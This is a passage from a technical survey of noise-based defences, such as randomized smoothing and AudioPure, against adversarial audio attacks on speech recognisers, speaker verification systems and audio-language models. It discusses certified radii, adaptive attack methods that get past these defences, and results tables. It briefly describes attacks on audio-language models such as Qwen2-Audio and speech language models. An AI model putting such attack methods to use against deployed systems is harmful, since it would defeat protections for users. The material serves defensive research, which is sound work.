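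Olivier and Raj give their noise scales as 0.1 and 0.2 in the text but as 0.01 and 0.02 in the tables. The text also puts the speech 10 to 14 dB above the weaker noise. At $\sigma=0.1$ that would require speech with an RMS level of 0.32 to 0.5, which is far louder than in ordinary recordings and would cut off the peaks. At 0.01 it requires 0.03 to 0.05, so the tables must be right. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It reports a signal-to-distortion ratio of 14.9 dB after adding noise at 0.01 to recordings from the same LibriSpeech collection.

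### The smallest useful noise scale

The ceiling on the radius can be turned round to give the least noise that could certify a target radius $R$:

$$\sigma_{\min}=\frac{R}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})}.$$

With 100,000 draws at $\alpha=0.001$, the certified radius can be at most 3.81 times the noise scale. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks classifiers of spoken digits with perturbations of L2 norm up to 0.253, which is 28 dB below the one-second example clip. Certifying that radius requires a noise scale of at least $0.253/3.81=0.066$, which makes the noise 2.4 dB louder than the speech. A million draws would lower the minimum only to 0.058.

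The formula assumes that every noisy copy gets the same label. If the true vote share is 99%, the divisor falls to 2.33 and $\sigma$ has to be about 0.11, which puts the noise nearly 7 dB above the speech. The minimum is therefore useful mainly for ruling out smaller values of $\sigma$, at which no base model can reach the target, however accurate.

A noise scale can also be needlessly small. Park and colleagues stopped at $\sigma = 0.02$, before the noise had noticeably lowered accuracy on spoken keywords, so a larger $\sigma$ would probably have given larger certified radii with little or no loss of accuracy.

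The formula is of little help for transcription, because no certificate can cover a 35 dB attack on a ten-second clip. The defender has to choose $\sigma$ by experiment, weighing errors on clean speech against errors under attack.

### What noise costs on clean speech

Olivier and Raj measured how much added noise reduced the accuracy of two recognisers, DeepSpeech2 and a Transformer, on clean LibriSpeech recordings. Without noise, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 9.7% and the Transformer 5.7%.

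| System | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 | 27% | 63% |
| with Gaussian augmentation | 11% | 16% |
| with speech enhancement | 17% | 33% |
| with augmentation and enhancement | 12% | 18% |
| with enhancement and voting | 14% | 26% |
| with augmentation and voting | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer | 12% | 35% |
| with enhancement | 9.1% | 19% |
| with enhancement and voting | 8.1% | 15% |

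Gaussian augmentation recovers most of the accuracy lost to the added noise. Olivier and Raj took a model trained on clean speech and fine-tuned it for one epoch with noise at the same $\sigma$ as the defence. With augmentation and ROVER voting, the WER was 9% at $\sigma=0.01$, slightly better than the undefended model's WER on clean recordings. At $\sigma=0.02$, the defence raised the WER by about two percentage points.

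Speech enhancement needs no retraining. The enhancer estimates the speech-to-noise power ratio $\xi$ in each frequency band at each moment and turns the band down accordingly. The standard Wiener version multiplies the band by $\xi/(1+\xi)$, so a band keeps 91% of its amplitude when speech has ten times the power of the noise, and 9% when the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Faint speech sounds are removed along with the noise, which may be why enhancement helps less than augmentation and adds no benefit when combined with it. Olivier and Raj also tried a neural enhancer, SEGAN, and got worse results, most likely because it was trained on everyday background noise instead of Gaussian noise.

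The Transformer was not trained on Gaussian noise, yet with enhancement and voting it did better at a noise scale of 0.01 than DeepSpeech2 with noise training. Stronger base models tolerate more noise. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 3.9% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, and noise at 0.01 did not raise it.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large recogniser on noisy speech takes a lot of computation. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) describes a way to adapt image classifiers by freezing the pretrained network and training only small added parts on noisy images. One variant, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and thin matrices of rank 2, that means training about 3,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The approach gave certified accuracy above 98% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it roughly matched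 a diffusion-based denoiser while training about a thousandth as many parameters. Whisper uses the same kind of Transformer layers, so the method should carry over to speech, but Fu and Wang tested it only on images.

A model trained with noise at a single $\sigma$ is specialised to that noise level. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained an image classifier on noise with $\sigma$ varied at random from 0 to 1. For $\sigma$ of 0.37 and above, this model could replace the separate models trained at fixed levels.

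### Denoise, then classify

A defender can put a denoiser in front of the classifier instead of training the classifier to handle noise, a method called denoised smoothing. The certificate still holds because the denoiser runs after the Gaussian noise is added to the clip.

Wu and colleagues built such a system, AudioPure, around a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to generate sound by reversing a process that gradually buries recordings in noise. AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model for waveforms with 200 steps, and processes a clip as follows:

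1. Add noise. After $n$ steps of the noising process the clip is $x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_n$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $n$ grows.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards for $n$ steps. At each step a network estimates the noise that remains and removes part of it.
3. Convert the cleaned waveform to a spectrogram and classify it.

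Dividing $x_n$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}$ gives the original clip plus noise of scale

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_n}{\bar\alpha_n}} .$$

The usual schedule for a 200-step model adds a variance of 0.0001 at step 1, 0.0002 at step 2 and so on. One step therefore corresponds to $\sigma=0.01$, and AudioPure's default of three steps corresponds to about $\sigma=0.024$.

The best number of steps depends on the size of the attack. Against perturbations with a peak of 0.002, a single step gave the highest accuracy, 94%. Against a peak of 0.016, five steps ($\sigma\approx0.039$) did best, with 69%. With ten steps ($\sigma\approx0.074$), accuracy was between 63% and 68% at every attack size from 0.002 to 0.016, so the noise itself must have caused most of the errors.

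For certificates Wu and colleagues used much more noise, at $\sigma=0.5$ and 1.0, which the same schedule reaches at about steps 67 and 117. Running the model backwards through all those steps for each of 100,000 noisy copies would take far too long, so they estimate the clean clip in one jump:

$$\hat x=\frac{x_n-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. They compare AudioPure with smoothing a plain classifier and with smoothing one trained on noise at the same level. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on the ten spoken digits, where guessing would score about 10%.

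| Method | $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain classifier | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| AudioPure | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 |
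| AudioPure | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

At a radius of 0.25, close to the attack budget, AudioPure certifies 40% of clips and the noise-trained classifier 39%. AudioPure is clearly ahead only at larger radii, where no method certifies many clips. The undefended classifier labelled every clean clip correctly, so more than half the accuracy is lost even without an attack.

The noise scales explain much of this. A radius of 0.253 needs $\sigma$ of at least 0.066, and the table's values of 0.5 and 1.0 are about 7.5 and 15 times that. Noise at 0.5 is 20 dB louder than the speech in the example clip. For AudioPure, $\sigma=1.0$ is worse than 0.5 at every radius in the table. An intermediate value such as 0.25 would probably have certified more clips at a radius of 0.253, since a vote share of about 84% is then enough to certify a radius of 0.25.

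The reported $\sigma$ may also be a variance instead of a standard deviation, because the appendix writes the noisy clip as $x+\sqrt{\sigma}\,z$. If the code did the same, the noise labelled 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.71, while the noise labelled 1.0 is unaffected because the square root of 1 is 1.

### Does the denoiser matter, or only the noise?

Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure's components separately in a speaker-verification system. They attacked the ECAPA-TDNN model with 50 steps of a PGD variant, using a peak perturbation of 30 in 16-bit units (about 0.0009 of full scale), which raised the equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure with one diffusion step reduced the error to 3.85%. Adding the noise without denoising reduced it to 4.05%, in about a tenth of the computing time. Scaling the signal down as the noising formula does, but without adding noise, left the error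 at 69.35%.

They also added plain Gaussian noise at three fixed scales, using one noisy copy of each recording and no vote:

| Defence | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.005$ | 2.20% | 4.75% |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.01$ | 2.95% | 3.80% |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.02$ | 4.35% | 5.30% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% |

With the attack fixed, 0.01 is the best of the three noise scales. At 0.005, some of the attack gets through, and at 0.02, the noise does more harm than the attack it removes. One AudioPure step adds noise at the same 0.01 scale, so the close match between the two rows is expected.

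These attacks were computed without accounting for the defence, which makes plain noise look better than it is. When Bai and colleagues computed the perturbation through the whole defended system, the error rate was 41.6% with plain noise at 0.01 and 10.4% with AudioPure. AudioPure's denoiser therefore matters, at least against an attacker who knows about it. A noise scale tuned against unaware attackers may be wrong for informed ones.

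### Noise shaped to human hearing

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but an attacker who uses masking hides the perturbation under loud speech sounds. *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise* (Mendes and Hogan, 2020) puts the defensive noise in the same places. The method splits the recording into short frames and computes the masking threshold $\theta$, the level below which a listener would not hear an added sound, for each frequency in each frame. It then increases the amplitude at that frequency by a random amount with mean $3k\theta$ and standard deviation $k\theta$, where $k$ sets the strength of the noise.

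The tests used LibriSpeech recordings and the targeted masking attack by Qin and colleagues. The comparison includes MP3 compression and quantisation, which rounds each 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of 256.

| Defence | WER against the attacker's sentence | WER on clean speech | WER of attacked speech against the true words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| Quantisation | 135% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
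| Shaped noise | 135% | 3.1% | 19.4% |

All three defences stop the attacker's sentence from appearing. Shaped noise does the least harm to clean speech, but it is the worst at recovering the speaker's words from an attacked clip. Over a range of small values of $k$, the recogniser returned no text for attacked clips, and it produced the true transcript only when the noise was stronger.

The attack in this test did not take the defence into account. Mendes and Hogan expected the randomness to make an informed attack harder, but did not try one. Their method also has no certificate. The amount of noise depends on the recording. The method only raises amplitudes and leaves the phase unchanged, so it acts more like a random equaliser than like added noise.

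The proof would still hold for noise with a fixed frequency shape, because the ellipsoid result for codec noise also applies to the waveform. If the noise were 10 dB stronger below 1 kHz than above it, the certified radius would be 3.2 times as large for perturbations confined to the low band as for those confined to the high band. A defender could base the shape on the average masking threshold of speech, which would fit each recording less exactly but keep the guarantee.

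### A different noise scale for each recording

One noise scale rarely suits every clip, because a clear, loud command may stay recognisable under noise that makes a mumbled one unintelligible. The system could instead choose $\sigma$ separately for each input. Hase and colleagues train a small network, the selector, to do this for images.

The simple proof then fails, because it needs the same noise distribution around the clean and the attacked clip. If the attack also changes the chosen $\sigma$, the two distributions differ in scale, and in high dimensions even a small difference in scale leaves them with little overlap. The length of a Gaussian noise vector with $n$ samples is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt n$, with a spread of only about $0.7\sigma$. For the one-second clip, $\sigma\sqrt n$ is $126.5\sigma$. If the attack makes the selector raise $\sigma$ by 1%, the typical length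 grows by about $1.3\sigma$, nearly twice the spread, and the total variation distance between the distributions is about 0.63 even if the clip itself is unchanged. For the ten-second clip, the distance is above 0.99. The votes around the clean clip then give almost no information about the votes around the attacked one.

Hase and colleagues repair the proof by smoothing the selector too. They run it on many noisy copies of the input and take the median, which is guaranteed to stay between two known bounds under any perturbation up to a chosen size $D$. The ordinary theorem applies to each fixed $\sigma$ between those bounds, so they certify the classifier across the range and keep the smallest radius, capped at $D$. If any $\sigma$ in the range gives a wrong label or an abstention, the radius is zero.

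This worst case removes much of the gain. On CIFAR-10, per-input noise beat a fixed noise scale when the attacker did not target the selector. When the certificate accounted for attacks on the selector, results were close to those of the fixed scale for small perturbations and could be worse at larger radii. These results are approximate because Hase and colleagues checked only the two bounds and the median of each range of noise scales.

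Volume is an exception, because scaling every clip to the same RMS level before adding noise is equivalent to adding more noise to louder recordings, and a certificate stated as an SNR still holds almost unchanged.

In 2026, Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict a helpful noise signal for each recording, which they mix with Gaussian noise. The method gives no certificates. With one step, its equal error rate on clean speech was 1.75%, against 2.95% for plain noise at level 0.01. When the attacker knew about the defence, the rate rose to 11.15%, close to AudioPure's 10.4%. Bai and colleagues also found that choosing AudioPure's number of diffusion steps for each recording was no more accurate than using one fixed step and took about 20 times as long.

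The case for adapting the noise is stronger in deepfake detection, where noise easily destroys the faint evidence of synthetic speech. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) found that fixed noise and randomised smoothing raised the clean equal error rate of one detector, AASIST, from 1.17% to between 9.8% and 14.4%. The paper's system first applies a light round of diffusion noising and denoising and checks how far the detector's score moves. If the shift is unusually large for a clean recording, the system treats the input as attacked and purifies it again from the start with much more noise. Otherwise, it passes the original recording to the detector.

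The check flagged more than 90% of attacked recordings, and clean error rates stayed within one percentage point of the undefended detectors' rates. On AASIST, the clean error rate plus the average error rate under three attacks came to 5.6%, compared with 12.6% when every input got the same purification. But attackers can also target the check. In a smaller test on AASIST, with an L-infinity attack that took the check into account, the combined error was 25%, compared with 20% for simply rounding the samples.

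## How well does smoothing hold up against attacks designed for it?

No certificate covers the 35 dB perturbations that do serious damage to speech recognisers, so the only way to test a smoothed model against them is to attack it. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker accounts for the noise. When Bai and colleagues tested a speaker-verification system protected by plain noise, attacks that accounted for the noise did far more damage than attacks that did not.

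### Why random noise can hide a weakness

A smoothed model adds fresh noise on every pass, so PGD gets a different gradient each time, even for the same perturbation. The attacker needs one perturbation that works on most noisy copies of the input, and the useful direction is the average gradient over all of them. The gradient from a single copy is that average plus a random error. If the error is large, PGD fails to find a harmful perturbation even though one exists, and the model looks robust.

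The standard correction, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over $K$ noise draws at every step:

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i),\,y\big).$$

Suppose the error in a single gradient is $s$ times as long as the average gradient over the noise. In 160,000 dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to that average gradient. If $g$ is the mean of the gradients from $K$ noise draws, its cosine similarity to the average gradient is therefore about $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/K}$. For $s=4$, this is 0.24 with one draw and 0.71 with 16. Using 16 draws takes 16 times the computation, which would turn a two-minute attack on Whisper into one of about half an hour.

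PGD also averages out some of the noise across steps, because each step draws new noise and the errors partly cancel. If the useful direction never changed, 200 steps of length $0.1\epsilon$ with $s=4$ would end at a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with one draw per step and 0.98 with 16. In a real network the direction changes as the perturbation grows, so averaging several draws per step could help more.

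Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, where a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. An attacker can run the step normally but treat it as the identity when computing gradients, which is called the straight-through estimator. Shamsaie and Modarressi attack their codec's quantiser this way. The approximation is good when the step's output stays close to its input. It makes no sense for a ROVER vote, whose inputs and outputs are words, so an attacker ignores the vote and raises the average loss of the passes that feed it.

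For a classifier, there is a better objective than the average loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that pass $i$ gives to the correct label. The attacker can maximise $-\log\frac1K\sum_i p_i$, the loss of the averaged prediction, whose gradient is

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\log p_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

If one pass gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on passes that still get the label right, which must change for the vote to change. This works less well for transcripts because the probability of a whole sentence can differ by many orders of magnitude between passes, so nearly all the weight would fall on one pass.

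Running an attack for more steps does not make up for leaving the defence out of its computation. When Bai and colleagues increased one attack from 10 to 50 to 200 steps, the undefended system's error rate rose from 26.7% to 69.35% to 81.2%. With AudioPure, the rates were 3.05%, 3.85% and 3.85%. An attack computed through the defence produced nearly three times as many errors, so the plateau at 3.85% was not the limit of what an attack could achieve.

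Randomness also means an attacker can succeed by retrying. If a system uses one noisy pass per request and an attacked command succeeds 10% of the time, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. An average error rate does not show this risk, which matters more for a voice lock than for dictation.

### The 2021 attack tests

Olivier and Raj measured how averaging gradients over several noise draws affects attacks on their smoothed recogniser. With one draw per step, PGD produced a WER of 29% at 35 dB and 66% at 20 dB. With 16 draws, WER rose to 34% and 70%. Noisy gradients had therefore helped the defence a little, but it kept most of its resistance at 35 dB. The small increase is consistent with the idea that PGD already averages over its steps, though a different kind of attack could still be stronger.

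Their main comparison of defences used 100 LibriSpeech utterances, attacked with PGD at SNRs from 35 down to 10 dB and with the Carlini-Wagner attack. That is roughly 2,000 words, at about 20 per utterance, and errors cluster within sentences, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Adding noise at test time improves robustness beyond what training on noisy speech achieves. A model fine-tuned on noisy speech had a WER of 50% under PGD at 35 dB when no noise was added at test time, and 30% when it was. Noise training makes the recogniser less sensitive in general, while test-time noise also forces the attacker to find a perturbation that works across many random versions of the recording.

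Voting barely improves accuracy under attack, although ROVER removed about a quarter of the errors on clean speech at $\sigma=0.01$. Voting corrects mistakes that differ between passes, but the attacker's perturbation is present in every pass and tends to cause similar mistakes in each. Using only one pass therefore loses some accuracy on clean speech but very little robustness.

Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.02 does not help against PGD at SNRs above 20 dB. The stronger noise itself causes more errors, which cancel out any benefit from weakening the attack. Doubling $\sigma$ does help against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. The SNR at which that attack succeeds falls from 14 dB to 8 dB, so the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large.

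Those two figures match the level of the defensive noise relative to speech with an RMS level of 0.05. The targeted attack seems to need a perturbation about as loud as that noise, and a listener would hear it.

The defence is much stronger against targeted attacks than untargeted ones, because a targeted attacker must control every word through the noise, while an untargeted attacker only has to disturb words that the noise has already made uncertain. Olivier and Raj concluded that inaudible perturbations could not break their strongest defence. This fits the targeted results, but a WER of about 30% at 35 dB would still ruin many transcripts.

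### Whisper with added noise

In their later study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj added noise at $\sigma=0.02$ to the input of Whisper base, one of the smaller versions. The noise reduced WER from 90.3% to 35.6% under an L2 PGD attack at 35 dB, but nearly tripled it on clean speech, from 3.4% to 9.6%. Noise at $\sigma=0.03$ gave worse results than $\sigma=0.02$ on clean speech and under attack at both 40 and 35 dB, so the best noise scale for this model is below 0.03.

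They mention neither gradient averaging nor voting. Given the 2021 results, the lack of voting probably makes little difference under attack, but ROVER might have recovered some of the lost accuracy on clean speech. The attack is harder to judge. If PGD ran through the noisy model with one draw per step, the 2021 check suggests that averaging would add perhaps five points to the 35.6%. If the perturbations came from the undefended model, an adaptive attack could do far more damage, as the speaker-verification figures show. The 35.6% should be read as a lower bound on the WER that an informed attacker would achieve at this size.

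Whisper base was far more robust to noise at this scale than DeepSpeech2 was before noise training, presumably because Whisper's training data contained many kinds of background noise. The experiment used Whisper base as released, so noise training might improve both figures.

### Why tested robustness exceeds the proof

In the tests, smoothing gave useful resistance to attacks at 35 dB. These are much larger than the attacks covered by the estimated certificate for a ten-second clip, which stops at about 59 dB. With noise at 0.02, the certificate would still fall short of 35 dB, since even 100,000 agreeing passes would certify only 48 dB.

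The Whisper result gives a rough measure of how pessimistic the theorem is. If we treat one minus the WER as the share of words the model gets right (an approximation, because WER also counts inserted words), the theorem's limit on how fast a vote share can fall applies to this share too. The attack lowered it from 90.4% to 64.4%. In the theorem's worst case, a perturbation of length $0.94\sigma$ would be enough to do this. The actual perturbation, at 35 dB on the ten-second example clip, was about $18\sigma$ long, roughly nineteen times that length.

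Older results on speaker recognition are consistent with this. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that smoothing needed a $\sigma$ of about ten times the attack's L-infinity limit to withstand an iterative attack. On a one-second clip, a perturbation at that limit in every sample would have an L2 norm of $12.6\sigma$, whereas smoothing can certify a radius of at most about $4\sigma$ with any practical number of draws.

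Part of the explanation is that the theorem allows for the worst possible base model, with a flat decision boundary exactly perpendicular to the perturbation. There is no reason to expect a trained recogniser to look like this. Its boundaries probably curve, and a direction that changes the output on one noisy copy may have little effect on the next. The attacker has to find a perturbation that works on most copies, which is larger than the one needed for any single copy.

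The attack may also have missed the most harmful perturbation. PGD searches a complicated surface from one starting point, so it can stop at a poor local maximum, even with averaged gradients. The true worst-case performance lies between the certified level and the tested one. Vote shares alone cannot support a larger radius, so raising the certified level would require more information about the network, such as a bound on how fast its outputs can change.

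Using few noise draws can also widen the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that classifies network traffic. The model's accuracy under attack exceeded its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this to using only 200 noise draws. That is certainly a factor, because at $\alpha=0.001$, 200 unanimous draws certify a radius of $1.83\sigma$, compared with $3.20\sigma$ for 10,000.

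Two other choices in that comparison favour the tested figure. The tested figure covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy covers every input and treats abstentions as errors. The perturbations were generated against a set of decision trees and then applied to the smoothed model, so they were weaker than an adaptive attack would be.

The gap is about as large for Shamsaie and Modarressi's spoken-dialogue system, where the strongest attacks have about 20 times the amplitude that the certificate covers.

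### Noise defences on newer speech models

Their study also contains the most demanding recent test of ordinary input smoothing. The attacker knows the whole defence and tries to make the dialogue model give a chosen reply, using 1,000 optimisation steps with five restarts. The attack succeeded in 91.7% of trials on the undefended model, 41.5% after training with Gaussian augmentation and 28.9% with input smoothing. As in Olivier and Raj's 2021 tests on a very different kind of model, adding noise at test time gave more protection than noise training alone.

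Smoothing raised the WER on clean conversations from 7.4% to 9.8% and lowered the score for taking turns at the right moment from 0.71 to 0.65. An adversarially trained version resisted the attack better, and a later section compares the two approaches.

White noise also makes large audio-language models, which answer spoken questions, much less accurate. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2-Audio with noise at peak levels of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. The model's WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.6% without noise to 7.3%, 15.6% and 27.9%. On a harder set of recordings, the weakest noise raised the WER from 5.3% to 21.3%. The quality of the model's answers also fell with each increase in noise.

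A standard denoiser did less harm, with a WER of 3.4%, and raised the share of attacked requests that the model handled safely from 20.5% to 99.2%. Djanibekov and colleagues crafted the attacks on the undefended model and then switched the defences on, though they describe their attacker as highly capable because it can compute gradients through the target model. The 99.2% therefore measures how fragile existing attacks are and is little evidence of how the denoiser would perform against an attacker who expects it.

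Several other recent tests have the same limitation:

- *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that Gaussian noise gave reasonable protection to speech denoisers, but only when it was loud enough to damage their output. The attacker did not adapt, and the paper warns that one who did might find perturbations that survive the noise.
- *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) studied an attack that keeps a speech language model talking. Small amounts of random noise, added after the attacker had computed the perturbation, did not stop it. The attack weakened as the noise approached the size of the perturbation.
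- *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tried noise reduction instead of added noise. At full strength it stopped every attack played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, but 70% of attacks supplied as digital files still worked. Weaker settings failed.

Random sampling inside a model can act as a defence even when no noise is added to the recording. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) found that diffusion-based enhancers were harder to manipulate with L2-bounded attacks than enhancers that predict the clean signal directly. Random sampling during the diffusion process made them harder still to manipulate. A gain like this needs checking with averaged gradients, because the randomness affects the attacker's gradients as well as the model's output.

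Attackers are also moving away from perturbations that noise easily disrupts. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a recording into a speech model's internal features, alters them, and uses a vocoder (a network that generates sound from features) to produce a new waveform. The paper compares this attack with several waveform attacks on Whisper-small, all computed on the undefended model. The table shows WER on English recordings.

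| Attack | No defence | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.4% |
| PGD variant with momentum | 77.7% | 27.3% |
| The same variant, with gradients steadied over nearby points | 78.8% | 42.4% |
| Altered features and vocoder | 75.4% | 70.9% |

AudioPure removes almost all of plain PGD's effect. The two momentum attacks do equal damage without a defence, but the one that uses gradients from random nearby points remains more effective against AudioPure. Using these gradients is similar to averaging over noise draws, and it helps the attack even though the attacker did not use AudioPure.

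The feature attack remains almost as effective. The vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform, so the new recording can sound nearly the same as the original while its individual samples differ greatly. In a listening test with ten volunteers, 86% of pairs were indistinguishable, and people who transcribed the altered clips made errors in only 5.5% of words. Neither a certified radius nor a test at a fixed SNR covers such an attack, since both assume that the attacker adds a small signal to the recording. AudioPure adds too little noise to mask these changes, and its denoiser does not remove them because they already resemble speech.

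A similar weakness appears in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), which attacks the components that turn speech into the discrete codes used by language models. After a conventional neural denoiser had processed the attacked audio, Whisper's WER was still 97%, while earlier attacks mostly left it between 7% and 16%. With AudioPure, the best defence in the comparison, WER was 21.6%.

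## Why do results change when the attack norm changes from L-infinity to L2?

Some of the attacks described so far had an L-infinity limit, which caps their peak, and others had an L2 limit, which caps their total size. Switching from L-infinity to L2 changes how much signal the attacker may add and where in the recording the attacker may put it. Either change can move a defence's score, and most published comparisons do not separate the two effects.

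### A box and a ball

In a recording with $d$ samples, an L-infinity limit of $e$ lets each sample change by at most $e$, so the permitted perturbations fill a $d$-dimensional box with half-width $e$. An L2 limit of $r$ permits a ball of radius $r$. The largest ball inside the box has radius $e$, because a perturbation confined to one sample cannot exceed $e$. The smallest ball containing the box has radius $e\sqrt d$, the distance from the box's centre to a corner.

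For the one-second clip, $\sqrt d$ is 126.5, so there is a wide choice of L2 budgets that could count as equal to a given peak limit. With $e=0.002$, four of them are:

| Way of matching the box | L2 budget | SNR on the one-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ball inside the box, $e$ | 0.002 | 70 dB |
| Ball with the same volume | 0.122 | 34 dB |
| Typical random point of the box, $e\sqrt{d/3}$ | 0.146 | 33 dB |
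| Smallest ball around the box, $e\sqrt d$ | 0.253 | 28 dB |

Matching the box and the ball by volume means little here because the two sets hardly overlap. Almost every point of the box lies within 0.002 of the typical distance from the centre, 0.146, and so outside the ball of equal volume, which has radius 0.122. Almost every point of that ball has some sample above 0.002 in magnitude and so lies outside the box.

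L-infinity PGD pushes many of the samples to the limit $e$, so the L2 norm of its perturbation usually lies between the typical value for a random point and the corner value. If every sample reaches the limit, the SNR is $20\log_{10}(\mathrm{RMS}/e)$, whatever the length of the clip. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, a limit of 0.002 can give an SNR of 28 dB, and a limit of 0.016, the largest tested against AudioPure, can give 10 dB.

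### Loud for a moment

Suppose an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.253 spreads the perturbation evenly over part of the one-second clip. The shorter the stretch, the louder it can be:

| Stretch attacked | Amplitude in each sample | Multiple of the 0.002 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole second | 0.002 | 1 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.0063 | 3.2 |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.0089 | 4.5 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.020 | 10 |
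| One sample | 0.253 | 126 |

Changing one consonant can change a word, and a faint consonant might last 50 milliseconds at an RMS level of 0.01. An L2 attacker can mask it with a perturbation nearly as loud, while the perturbation from an L-infinity attacker limited to 0.002 stays at least 14 dB below it.

The two norms differ much less in how strongly they limit an attack at a single frequency. With the same numbers, an L2 attacker can play a steady tone of amplitude 0.0028 for the whole second. An L-infinity attacker can reach 0.0025 at the same frequency with a square wave that switches between +0.002 and −0.002. An L-infinity limit therefore hardly restricts how much an attacker can concentrate the perturbation in frequency, although it does prevent concentration in time.

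A rough calculation shows when concentration helps. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The most an attacker can gain is

$$e\,\|g\|_1\ \text{ in the box}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\|g\|_2\ \text{ in the ball},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve across the clip, the L2 attacker with $r=0.253$ gains 1.25 times as much as the L-infinity attacker. If the gradient is spread evenly over one twentieth of the clip and is zero elsewhere, the L2 attacker gains 4.5 times as much.

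With a budget of 0.146 instead, those ratios drop to 0.72 and 2.6. The L2 attack can therefore look weaker or stronger than the L-infinity attack, depending on how the budget is converted between norms and how unevenly the model's weak spots are spread over time.

### Spoken digits under both norms

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure, the diffusion-based denoising defence described in the section on noise scale, under both norms. They used a peak limit of 0.002 for the L-infinity attacks and an L2 budget of 0.253, which is 0.002 times the square root of 16,000. The L2 attacker could therefore use every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker. The table gives the percentage of spoken digits classified correctly after 10-step and 100-step PGD attacks computed through each defence.

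| Defence | No attack | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 65 |
| AudioPure on the waveform | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| AudioPure on the spectrogram | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 |

Simple filters gave no protection under either norm. Wu and colleagues tried averaging neighbouring samples, taking their median, downsampling, low-pass filtering and band-pass filtering. With each of the five, accuracy fell to 1% after 100 L-infinity attack steps and to zero after 100 L2 steps.

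Waveform purification reaches 84% accuracy under both norms. This may be partly because Gaussian noise's ability to hide a perturbation depends mainly on the perturbation's L2 length, and an L-infinity perturbation near a corner of the L-infinity box is almost as long as the L2 budget allows. Averaging the attacker's gradients over more noise draws barely changed the accuracy, so noisy gradients probably explain little of the 84%.

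Spectrogram purification loses 22 points when the attack norm changes from L-infinity to L2. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a spectrogram holds less information than the waveform. The timing of the attack may also matter, because a short burst greatly changes a few columns of the spectrogram, especially in quiet moments, where the logarithm magnifies the change. The spectrogram and waveform purifiers are also different diffusion models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of representation.

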